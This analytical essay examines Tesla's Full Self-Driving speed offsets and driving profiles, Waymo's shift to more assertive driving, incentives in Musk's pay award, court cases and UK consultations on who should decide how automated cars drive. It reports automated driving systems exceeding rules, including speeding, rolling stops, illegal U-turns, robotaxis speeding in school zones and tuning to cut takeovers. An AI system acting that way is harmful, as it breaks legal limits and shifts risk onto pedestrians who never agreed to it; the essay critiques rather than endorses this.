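Musk has a personal stake too. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025. It has 12 blocks of about 35 million shares, each roughly 1% of the company. To earn the first block, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational goals. The next block needs $2.5 trillion and two goals, and so on. One of the goals is "10 Million Active FSD Subscriptions", defined as a daily average of at least 10 million paid subscriptions over three months.

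Musk could earn 11 of the 12 blocks without meeting the subscription goal. But eight of the goals concern profit, and the easiest requires $50 billion of adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and certain other costs) over four quarters. In the year to June 2026, Tesla made about $15 billion by that measure. The product goals may therefore matter more in the early years.

Tesla needs almost six times its current number of subscriptions to reach 10 million. It added about 270,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach the goal in 2034, about a year before the award expires, so the goal is difficult but plausible.

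The goal is measured by payments, with no condition about crashes or traffic offences. Most sales targets are like this, but it means that a profile that wins subscribers by speeding helps meet the goal as much as one that wins them by driving well. In an interview that Tesla filed in September 2025, its board chair, Robyn Denholm, said of the award's targets, "It’s the goals that the Company has as well."

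The award also protects Musk against regulation. If new laws or enforcement policies restrict FSD so much that they substantially hurt Tesla's ability to reach 10 million, then from September 2028 he could earn shares on market value alone, without meeting the required number of operational goals. This softens the incentive somewhat, because he could still earn the shares if FSD were banned, though a ban could also keep Tesla from reaching the necessary market value.

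### Fewer takeovers

Tesla also wants to know why drivers take over from FSD, so in spring 2026 it added a menu where they can choose a reason. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) lists the options as preference, comfort, critical and navigation. The answers are noisy. For example, the site's writer selects "preference" when he reverses into a parking space himself, although FSD did nothing wrong.

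Speed is a common reason for drivers to take over, according to IT之家, and some owners say they often switch FSD off because of it. A company could therefore make its cars speed just by trying to reduce takeovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 in 100 drivers on a certain road take over because the car is too slow when it keeps to the limit, and four in 100 take over because it is too fast when it drives 10% over the limit. An engineer who counts takeovers will choose the faster setting, even if nobody decided to break the law. The count doesn't include pedestrians on that road because they can't take over.

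Whether Tesla tunes its software like this isn't public. More assertive driving can also lead drivers to take over. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (2026), the writer describes signalling left three times to leave a lane that was about to end. FSD cancelled the signal each time and stayed in the lane, where it could pass other cars before merging. He wasn't in a hurry and found the manoeuvre inconsiderate, so he drove home himself.

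Tesla's Mad Max mode was also good marketing. The name got the mode into the news within days, and Tesla reposted someone's advice to use it when "running late", which advertised it as a way to save time. A car that never exceeds the limit probably can't save much time on an ordinary trip just by using faster lanes.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo has also moved toward more assertive driving, although it has no monthly subscribers to FSD-style software and no driver to blame. In a statement about San Francisco, Waymo (2022) rejected hard rules such as always staying at least 40 cm from any other object, because its cars have to squeeze between double-parked trucks and oncoming traffic. It wrote that new software had made its cars behave "more confidently".

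SFist (2025), citing a San Francisco Chronicle report, described Waymos that begin to roll forward at a crossing when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, which is technically against the rules. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the Chronicle, "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable." According to SFist's paraphrase, the company also wanted passengers to arrive a bit sooner.

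Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, was more direct about the business reason. He told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader complains that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

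Margines's point about predictability is reasonable. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove in merging situations with an automated car and then described its behaviour. One complained that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop", but another said they became more cautious when its behaviour seemed reckless. A car can be easier to predict when it commits to going, as long as the other driver doesn't have to get out of its way.

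Ludwick gave an example of bending a rule for a good reason. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line and go round. The rulebooks for nuTonomy's cars ranked one rule above another to resolve a similar conflict. A conflict between rules doesn't explain the illegal U-turn that police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make in September 2025, since no other rule required it. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents.

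There is little evidence that Waymos roll through stop signs. One San Franciscan told Bindley that a friend had seen it happen, and Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. If a Waymo did roll through one, it may have been a mistake.

Waymo also claims that the change made its cars safer, but SFist hadn't seen the data. The company reports that, over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. That is a strong record if the comparison is fair. But the figure combines miles from before and after the change, so it doesn't show how the added assertiveness affected safety.

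### What a shorter trip is worth to a robotaxi

A robotaxi company earns money per ride, so it gains directly when each ride takes less time. The number of rides per hour is:

rides per hour = 60 / (minutes with a passenger + minutes driving to the pick-up + minutes standing still)

Suppose the average ride takes 15 minutes, the drive to the next passenger takes 5, and boarding and waiting take another 5. If more assertive driving cuts the driving time by 10%, boarding and waiting still take 5 minutes.

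| | Cautious | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| With a passenger | 15 min | 13.5 min |
| Driving to the pick-up | 5 min | 4.5 min |
| Standing still | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total per ride | 25 min | 23 min |
| Rides per hour | 2.40 | 2.61 |
| Rides in a 16-hour day | 38.4 | 41.7 |

A 10% cut in driving time lets each car complete 8.7% more rides. If a ride brings in $20 and there are enough customers for the extra rides, each car earns about $67 more per day, and a fleet of 1,000 cars earns about $24 million more per year. Without that extra demand, the company can serve the same customers with 8% fewer cars.

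These numbers are made up, and 10% is probably too high for a busy city, where a car that hurries often just reaches the next red light sooner. Waymo may gain more from attracting customers like Jeffries than from saving time on each trip. She had avoided Waymo for all downtown trips, so a car that can get around a double-parked van wins rides that extra speed alone wouldn't.

Musk's pay award also includes a goal of one million robotaxis in commercial operation, so the same calculation will apply to Tesla if its driverless service grows.

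### Who gets the time and who takes the risk

The people who gain from a faster profile and the people who pay for it are only partly the same:

| | Car with FSD | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Driver and passengers | Passengers |
| Extra income | Tesla, if the profile helps sell subscriptions | The company, through more rides |
| Traffic offence | Ticket for the driver | In California, a notice to the company |
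| Damages after a crash | Driver, sometimes also Tesla | Probably the company |
| Extra risk of injury | Occupants and people outside | Occupants and people outside |

Tesla can charge owners $99 a month for FSD while they remain responsible for paying their own speeding tickets. A robotaxi company can't hold its passengers responsible for traffic offences, so it has more reason to follow the rules. Waymo's cars still became more assertive, but for most of the time this was happening, police in California couldn't cite a car without a driver.

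The last row of the table matters most because people outside the car haven't agreed to the risk. A 10% offset saves 11 seconds over a kilometre past a school. That time is worth six cents to a driver who values an hour at $20, but much of the added danger falls on children who can't tell which profile is on. When Musk defended aggressive merging in 2019, he left it to drivers to accept the risk of a fender bender, which gave the drivers of other cars no say.

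Marc Schreiber was walking over a crossing in front of a Waymo on his way to the gym in San Francisco, and the car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He told Bindley that this caught him off guard, and that he had liked Waymos better when they followed traffic law strictly.

Assertive driving can also help other drivers. A car that hesitates at every junction delays everyone behind it, so taking safe gaps promptly saves them time too. This is a good argument for assertiveness within the law, but a weaker one for speeding, because a car doing 55 in a 50 zone saves the car behind no time unless that car speeds too.

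### What pushes the other way

Tesla's legal position is that the driver is responsible, but a jury can still find the company partly at fault. A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025, over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver of a Model S had Autopilot on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

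Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In its latest known filing, from November, Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The woman's estate and her boyfriend answer that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

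Others have joined in because the case could affect every maker of such systems. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warn that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a limit that would reduce the total to roughly $172 million.

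The case shows that a driver's obvious carelessness doesn't necessarily protect the maker, although it wasn't about a driving profile and Autopilot is a simpler system than FSD. If FSD crashed while speeding because of its profile, the victim's lawyers could argue that Tesla had designed and sold the speeding. No court seems to have heard that argument.

The $243 million verdict equals what about 205,000 American subscribers pay in a year. Tesla had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it can easily afford one such verdict, though a steady stream of them would be harder to afford.

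Recalls deter carmakers less than one might expect. In the rolling-stop recall, Tesla lost little more than one minor function. A carmaker that expects to lose a feature at worst has little reason besides bad publicity not to try it.

Access to markets has had a clearer effect. Tesla believes FSD increases demand for its cars wherever the system is available, so without approval Tesla loses car sales as well as subscriptions. Weeks before a possible EU vote, Tesla asked the RDW to cut its European speed offset from 50% to 10%. Tesla hasn't said it asked for the cut to win votes, but the timing makes that likely. In the United States, where Tesla doesn't need permission in advance, its profiles have no published maximum speed.

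Insurance could also discourage speeding if insurers knew which profile a driver used and charged more for fast profiles. No insurer is publicly known to do this. An insurer would first need crash rates for each profile, and only Tesla is likely to have those.

### What other carmakers offer

Other carmakers besides Tesla also let assisted cars exceed the speed limit. General Motors' hands-free highway system, Super Cruise, holds a speed the driver sets. As of 2025 it worked at up to 85 mph, above the limit on almost every American road. Ford launched its own system, BlueCruise, in Britain in 2023 for use at up to 80 mph on motorways with a 70 mph limit.

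BMW has offered something closer to Tesla's offset. In many of its cars, the cruise control can set the car's speed to the detected limit plus a margin the driver chooses, up to 15 km/h. In a 30 km/h zone, that allows 45, the same as Tesla's old 50% offset. On a motorway with a limit of 120, it allows 135, while Tesla's would have allowed 180 if nothing else had capped it. Regulation 171's ban on default offsets applies to systems like FSD and doesn't seem to cover ordinary cruise control.

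All three makers let the driver adjust the distance to the car ahead. None of them seems to sell a named profile like Tesla's in the United States, which sets for the driver how far the car exceeds the speed limit.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. Super Cruise and BlueCruise work on highways, where a driver can keep the same set speed for an hour. FSD also drives through towns, where the limit may change every few minutes and the right speed depends on parked cars, bends and children. A driver can't keep entering new speeds, so the software needs a general instruction about how fast to go. Tesla therefore needs profiles, or something like them, but none of them has to go above the limit, since Tesla could offer five driving styles that all stay below it.

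## Who should decide how assertively a car drives?

Deciding how assertively a car drives involves setting the outer limits, turning a mode name like Hurry into a speed and a following distance, and choosing between brisk and gentle driving for a particular trip. The owner, the maker, the regulator and the public could share these choices. Few people would object to an owner choosing gentle driving. The argument is mostly about who sets the outer limits and whether those limits may allow the car to break the law.

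### The owner

The person supervising a Level 2 car has a good claim to choose how it drives, because they get the ticket if the choice is illegal. Owners also have information that the software lacks, such as whether a passenger is carsick, the tyres are worn, or the driver is tired and wants more time to react.

Lawyers and philosophers have debated a life-and-death version of this choice. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) imagines an automated car that cannot avoid killing someone. The passenger has already set a knob to altruistic, impartial or egoistic, which determines whom the car protects. In a version with a continuous knob, the passenger's life gets a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the option with the smaller result.

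Suppose the passenger has chosen a weight of 0.6 for their own life, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian's. Swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and going straight would kill the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. The car multiplies each probability by the weight and picks the lower score. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were only 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

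The case for the knob is partly legal. A human driver who saves their own life at someone else's expense can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same decision is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. Contissa and colleagues argue that giving the choice to the passenger could make the defence available again. The passenger could also change the setting, for example when there is a child in the car.

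The same arithmetic applies fairly well to everyday driving. A 10% offset past a school saves a driver about six cents' worth of time per kilometre. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, an impartial owner should accept the offset only if it adds fewer than six deaths per billion kilometres. An owner who sets the knob to 0.9 gives their own interests nine times the weight of other people's, and would accept up to 54.

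But the legal argument doesn't extend to speeding. According to Contissa and colleagues, necessity usually requires a present danger of serious bodily harm that the person didn't cause and can't otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. Being late for work meets none of these conditions, so letting owners choose to speed doesn't give anyone a defence they would otherwise lack.

Another part of the paper applies much better to driving modes. Following the philosopher Patrick Lin, Contissa and colleagues write that if the knob allows an illegal choice, the maker is liable along with the passenger. It is hard to say which crash settings are illegal. They doubt that the law would accept a passenger choosing 0.95, a setting at which the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk, but they leave the threshold to each legal system. The threshold for speed is clearer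 because limits are posted. By their reasoning, a maker that offers an offset above the speed limit should share the liability for its use.

The obvious objection to letting owners decide is that much of the risk falls on other people. Human drivers already choose their own speed, and the law fines them for speeding rather than making it impossible. An owner could argue that driving modes should be treated the same way. But a setting also applies on streets the owner hasn't reached yet, whereas a driver pressing the accelerator can at least see the street.

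It would be better to let owners choose any driving style within the law. They could then choose a gentler style for a carsick passenger or worn tyres, or a more assertive one to overtake a tractor. An owner who insisted on speeding could still do so by pressing the accelerator themselves.

### One setting for everyone?

According to Contissa and colleagues, the philosophers Gogoll and Müller reached the opposite conclusion about crashes, arguing that a mandatory setting, the same in every car, is in society's interest. They reasoned that owners face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better with a car that protects its own passengers first, but everyone is less safe when all cars do so.

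Contissa and colleagues cite some evidence of such a conflict. In three online surveys from 2015, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

The dilemma can arise with speed too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two owners use the same road. Setting a car to speed is worth 2 points to its owner in saved time and costs the other owner 3 points in added danger. One owner's result is then:

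| | Other owner keeps to the limit | Other owner speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the limit | 0 | −3 |
| Speeds | 2 | −1 |

This owner gains 2 points by speeding, whatever the other does. The same is true for the other owner, so both speed and each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. A speed limit is a way out of this dilemma, but a speed offset brings it back by letting cars exceed the limit.

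The result depends on the numbers. If the added danger took away only 1 point, two speeding owners would each end up with 1 point, and neither would want a common rule. But pedestrians gain nothing from the saved time, so they lose with either set of numbers. A mandatory speed limit makes sense for them even if no driver wants one.

The argument is weaker for assertive driving within the law, because a car that takes safe gaps promptly also helps the drivers behind it. Requiring every car to wait for an eight-second gap could leave everyone worse off.

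*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* presents arguments against both personal and mandatory ethics settings and defends a third option, having no ethics setting at all. Whatever its merits in a crash, this option isn't available for ordinary driving, because every car keeps some distance from the one in front and somebody has to choose how much.

### The maker

An owner can't tell whether a driving profile adds six deaths per billion kilometres or 54. The maker can estimate this much better because it knows how often the cameras misread a sign and how accurately the software estimates an oncoming car's speed. It can also correct a bad setting within weeks.

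Some developers have asked for this freedom. In 2018, two British law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, asked how automated cars should treat road rules, including whether a company could program its cars never to mount the pavement. FiveAI, a British developer, wanted to leave this to each company. Volvo answered that a car should be able to resolve any conflict that mounting the pavement might create, and that if it cannot, the pavement should be outside the area where it may drive.

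Volvo's test works well for speed. FSD misread most of the 30 km/h zone signs in the Belgian test, so by the same logic it shouldn't offer an offset in such zones until Tesla has fixed the problem. Tesla would probably be the first to know when the problem was fixed.

Letting makers decide is a problem because they compete for customers. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed research centre, told the commissions that any tolerance above the speed limit would "effectively become the new limit" as manufacturers tried to make their cars attractive. Similarly, Contissa and colleagues expect that if producers fix the setting for crashes, they will tend to favour passengers, because passengers buy the cars.

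Charles Fox, a computer scientist at the University of Lincoln, told the commissions about informal conversations with a car maker known for "assertiveness and masculinity". The company had shown some interest in programming its cars to deal with other road users in a way that suited the brand. Fox didn't name the company, and its interest doesn't show that it built such cars, but his account suggests that some makers may see assertive driving as a selling point.

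A maker could answer that crashes are bad for business, so it already has a reason to be careful. This argument is more convincing for a robotaxi company than for a maker whose customers pay the fines, as the earlier comparison of costs suggests. The more a maker has to pay for crashes and traffic violations, the safer it is to let that maker decide how assertively its cars drive.

Openness would also help. Of the 115 people and organisations that answered a question about ethics policies, 71 wanted developers to publish them and 11 didn't, according to the Scottish Law Commission. Some worried that companies would write such policies for publicity. A driving profile leaves less room for that, because a maker could publish the highest speed each profile permits on each kind of road.

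### The regulator

A child crossing the road has no say in the driving profile an owner chooses or in a manufacturer's sales plan. A regulator can act for the child and others like them, and can also consider the whole fleet, where small risks add up.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford, thinks the debate about unavoidable crashes has distracted people from these small risks. He writes in *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day* that ordinary situations such as crosswalks raise the hard questions. A given owner's car may never have to choose whom to kill in a crash, but every car has to choose gaps and speeds on every trip.

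A rough calculation shows why scale matters. If each of the 1.75 million cars with an FSD subscription chose a gap in traffic ten times a day, the fleet would make about 6.4 billion such choices a year. If choosing slightly shorter gaps added one injury per billion choices, about six more people would be injured each year. Neither an individual owner nor a court looking at one crash at a time would notice the difference.

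The case against letting the regulator decide is that it knows less than the maker and moves more slowly. It isn't always stricter, either; the RDW approved an offset of 50%. Nobody can write down in advance what a car should do in every situation, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) warns that expecting regulators to do so would place "an impossible burden" on them.

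But a regulator doesn't have to specify everything. It can set a maximum speed and a minimum following distance, test whether cars comply, and leave the rest unregulated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly wanted regulators to set the parameters of their safe-distance formula. Ranked rules would make this split between regulator and owner fairly easy to build, since the owner's preferences could rank below the regulator's requirements.

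*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a similar compromise for crashes, a hybrid of mandatory and personal settings. It draws on research into how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Presentation matters for driving profiles too. Tesla moved new American owners from Standard to Sloth without removing any options, and this probably changed the way many of them drive.

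### The public

Regulators need some idea of what they are trying to achieve. Himmelreich argues that when a question concerns everyone in a city or society, they need to agree on an answer. How much danger to accept on a street in exchange for faster traffic is such a question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

The British consultation is one of the few serious attempts to ask when a self-driving car should depart from road rules. In November 2018, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission invited views on whether such a car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians.

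A careful human driver might mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an ambulance past, or to get by an oncoming car on a narrow street. The commissions asked whether automated cars should do so for the same reasons. They also asked about a policy under which a car would brake for a person in the road but never swerve onto the pavement.

For speed, the commissions started from British police guidelines, which suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. They listed three possible reasons to let automated cars use this tolerance, but didn't take a side: avoiding a collision, avoiding sharp braking where the limit drops, and keeping traffic moving. Tesla's current European offset of 10% would fit within the tolerance, while the old 50% offset would have been far outside it.

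The consultation drew 178 responses. On speeding, 123 respondents gave an opinion, and they split about evenly between never and sometimes. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, also polled 2,201 motorists. The results that the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart reported include these:

| What the car might do | Reason | In favour | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement | Let an emergency vehicle pass | 56% | 124 respondents |
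| Mount the pavement | Avoid a collision | 52% | 124 respondents |
| Mount the pavement | Keep traffic flowing | 37% | 124 respondents |
| Speed within the tolerance | Safety | 85% | RAC poll |
| Speed within the tolerance | Avoid sharp braking | 75% | RAC poll |
| Speed within the tolerance | Keep traffic flowing | 68% | RAC poll |

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. The motorists the RAC asked would be inside the car. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% of respondents said automated cars should never mount the pavement. People who choose to answer a government consultation aren't typical either.

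Still, in both sets of figures, support is highest when the reason is safety or an emergency and lowest when it is traffic flow. Neither the commissions nor the RAC asked whether a car should speed because its owner is in a hurry, but the International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, raised the issue itself. It could accept some speeding to overtake safely, but never "at the request of a user". Tesla's speed offset lets the user make such a request without giving a reason.

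### Is a little speeding ever necessary?

Some respondents thought that a car must sometimes speed to stay safe. Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the example of a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. Speeding up might be the only way to get past in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, responded to this kind of example by saying that makers should program cars to avoid such situations. It would accept a car breaking the speed limit only slightly and briefly, such as on a slope.

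The charity is mostly right, because a car that can see far enough ahead doesn't need to start the manoeuvre. But a lorry can break down at any moment, so the charity can't be right every time. A rule could let a car exceed the speed limit only for as long as it takes to avoid a collision. That exception wouldn't justify a speed offset that a driver leaves on all day.

Respondents also disagreed about what the police tolerance means. The Crown Prosecution Service wrote that tolerances are about enforcement and don't permit anyone to drive above the limit. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, said tolerances allow for old speedometers and brief human inattention, and that neither excuse applies to an automated car. But Transport Canada, the Canadian government department, said it was arguable that makers should be able to allow 5 to 10 km/h over the limit in mixed traffic, because differences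 in speed can contribute to collisions. The research on speed shows that this argument is stronger for motorways than for towns.

The question about pedestrians produced the strongest reactions. About 60 of the 125 respondents were firmly against letting a car edge forward if someone who didn't move might get hurt. One of them wrote, "I cannot believe you are even contemplating this". About 30 respondents made a case for allowing it.

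Fox argued in favour on the grounds that if a car always yields, people will learn to step in front of it and it will never get anywhere. He concluded that the car must pose a small but credible threat, although it would hardly ever have to carry it out. Wayve, a British developer, also expected that cars would need to edge forward in most city centres, but it opposed mounting the pavement to keep traffic flowing.

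Fox's argument explains why a perfectly timid car could fail, but it doesn't follow that the car must be allowed to hit anyone. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately touching them. A car can creep towards a moving crowd and still stop for a person who doesn't move. Some pedestrians would exploit this, but most people don't deliberately block cars.

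After reading the responses, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that a "digital highway code" with a precise rule for every case wasn't possible. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators could work out how road rules apply to automated cars, perhaps modelled on a working group in Singapore chaired by an independent expert. They left the speeding question open at that stage.

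Respondents split evenly over whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit, and the commissions were no closer to a rule. But nobody in the consultation wanted the cars to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads, at least for now. That agreement would have been enough to reject a 50% offset seven years before the RDW approved one, so the split doesn't prove that the public can't decide.

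### What changes without a driver?

The owner of a driverless car has little claim to decide how assertively it drives, because there is no supervising driver to take responsibility. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales planned for this in 2018, using speeding as their example. If a camera caught a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, the registered keeper would tell the police that the car was driving itself and hand over the data. The police would then look for the cause.

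If a temporary speed limit had poor signs, the highway authority could improve them. The police could prosecute an owner who had failed to install an update. If the software seemed to be at fault, the case would go to a safety agency, which could act against the company behind the system, with measures ranging from an improvement notice to a fine or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of approval.

This procedure would have suited Lambert, who paid his speeding ticket in Quebec without finding out why his Tesla was doing 78 km/h. But he was supervising a Level 2 car, so he would have remained the driver even under the British proposals. For cars that drive themselves, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report that 86% of consultees agreed that a company should take responsibility for each system, and 89% that a regulator should be able to penalise that company.

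The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted many of the final recommendations of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022). Under the Act, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. Before the government authorises a car, it must be satisfied that the car can drive itself "safely and legally", as the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains. A car designed to exceed the speed limit would have trouble meeting the requirement to drive legally.

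The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. British law already judges human drivers by the careful and competent standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. In its draft principles of June 2026, the department proposed keeping to that standard rather than setting a higher one.

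The department stresses that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. This weakens the argument that a car should speed because everyone else does. Obeying traffic rules is also one of the five kinds of behaviour the department based its draft on.

The standard still leaves room for judgement. A careful and competent driver will sometimes cross a line to get round a parked van, and probably sometimes mounts a kerb for an ambulance. Under the Act, the test in such cases is what a good driver would do, so somebody has to decide who counts as one. The Department for Transport mentions a benchmark that the RDW is considering for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Such a driver seems unlikely to ask for a 50% offset.

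None of this is in use yet. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the consultation on the draft, which contains ten principles, closed on 9 September 2026. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. An earlier law, from 2018, lets the government list vehicles as automated, but it had listed none as of June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

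In July 2026, California police gained the power to send notices to the makers of driverless cars on the state's roads. By early December, no public count of these notices seemed to exist, so it is too early to say whether they have changed how the cars drive.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen Model Ys and a human observer in the front seat of each. Passengers soon posted videos of mistakes. In one, a car signals left in a turn lane, abandons the turn halfway through and heads into an oncoming lane. Others show cars speeding, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

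NHTSA responded within days that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) quotes the full statement, in which the agency promised to take any necessary action after assessing the reports. Four months later, the agency used nearly the same words about Mad Max, but it also stressed that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible, which it couldn't easily have said about the robotaxis in Austin.

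The speeding complaint has since been raised in a formal petition, which NHTSA received on 23 September 2026. The petition claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones, and it links to three videos from social media. NHTSA opened file DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. It counts four incidents and no crashes, injuries or deaths. Under federal rules, the agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, and Lambert puts the deadline at around 21 January 2027. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.

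NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, all from model year 2026. Lambert suspects that this estimate includes registered cars that Tesla isn't using, because volunteers who track the fleet counted only a few dozen active ones in June. Four incidents would look worse among a few dozen cars than among 1,000, but either rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars pass a school.

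The incidents may have been mistakes, since FSD handled part-time limits badly in the Australian test. Or the software may have recognised the limit and followed faster traffic anyway. For a supervised Tesla, that difference could affect how a court divides the blame between the driver and the company. A robotaxi passenger isn't supervising the car, so Tesla would be responsible for the speeding either way.

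### Should responsibility follow the objective?

It is tempting to settle all these cases with one principle: whoever sets the car's objective should answer for what the car does. It sounds fair, and for robotaxis it gives a clear result. It gets harder when several parties have had a hand in the objective:

| Case | Who shaped the objective | Who gets the speeding or stop-sign ticket |
|---|---|---|
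| Rolling stop | Tesla wrote the conditions, the owner enabled it | Driver |
| 10% offset in Europe | Tesla offers it, the RDW approved it, the driver selects it | Driver |
| Mad Max | Tesla sets the speeds, the owner picks the name | Driver |
| Driverless car in California | The company | Nobody, but the company gets a notice |

In the first three cases, the principle would move some of the responsibility from the driver to Tesla. It would move more for Mad Max than for the offset, because a driver who selects 10% knows what they are asking for. The rolling stop comes closest to following the principle today, because Tesla had to remove the function even though the driver would have got the ticket.

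The RDW's role in the offset is harder to judge. If approving an objective counted as setting it, a regulator would be responsible for every driver who used what it approved, and few regulators would approve anything. It seems more sensible to require regulators to publish their reasons and correct their mistakes, and to keep liability with those who sell and use the function.

Software that learns from people causes a different problem. If FSD learns its users' preferences, as Tesla plans, a driver who often presses the accelerator may shape the objective without meaning to. The people whose driving Tesla recorded for training have also shaped it, and nobody would fine them for how the car drives. The principle makes sense here only if "setting" the objective means deciding what the software may learn, which is up to the maker.

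The principle also doesn't help with mistakes. FSD sped in the Belgian test although nobody had given it that objective, and somebody still has to answer for the speeding. The maker is the obvious candidate because only it can fix the software. A supervising driver who could see the sign and had time to brake also bears some responsibility.

So the principle works best when the car breaks rules by design, and even then a supervising driver should bear some responsibility. A driver who watches the car go 78 in a 50 zone and does nothing has also made a choice. Lambert would still deserve his ticket, but Tesla would owe him and the people on that street an explanation of why the car drove that fast.
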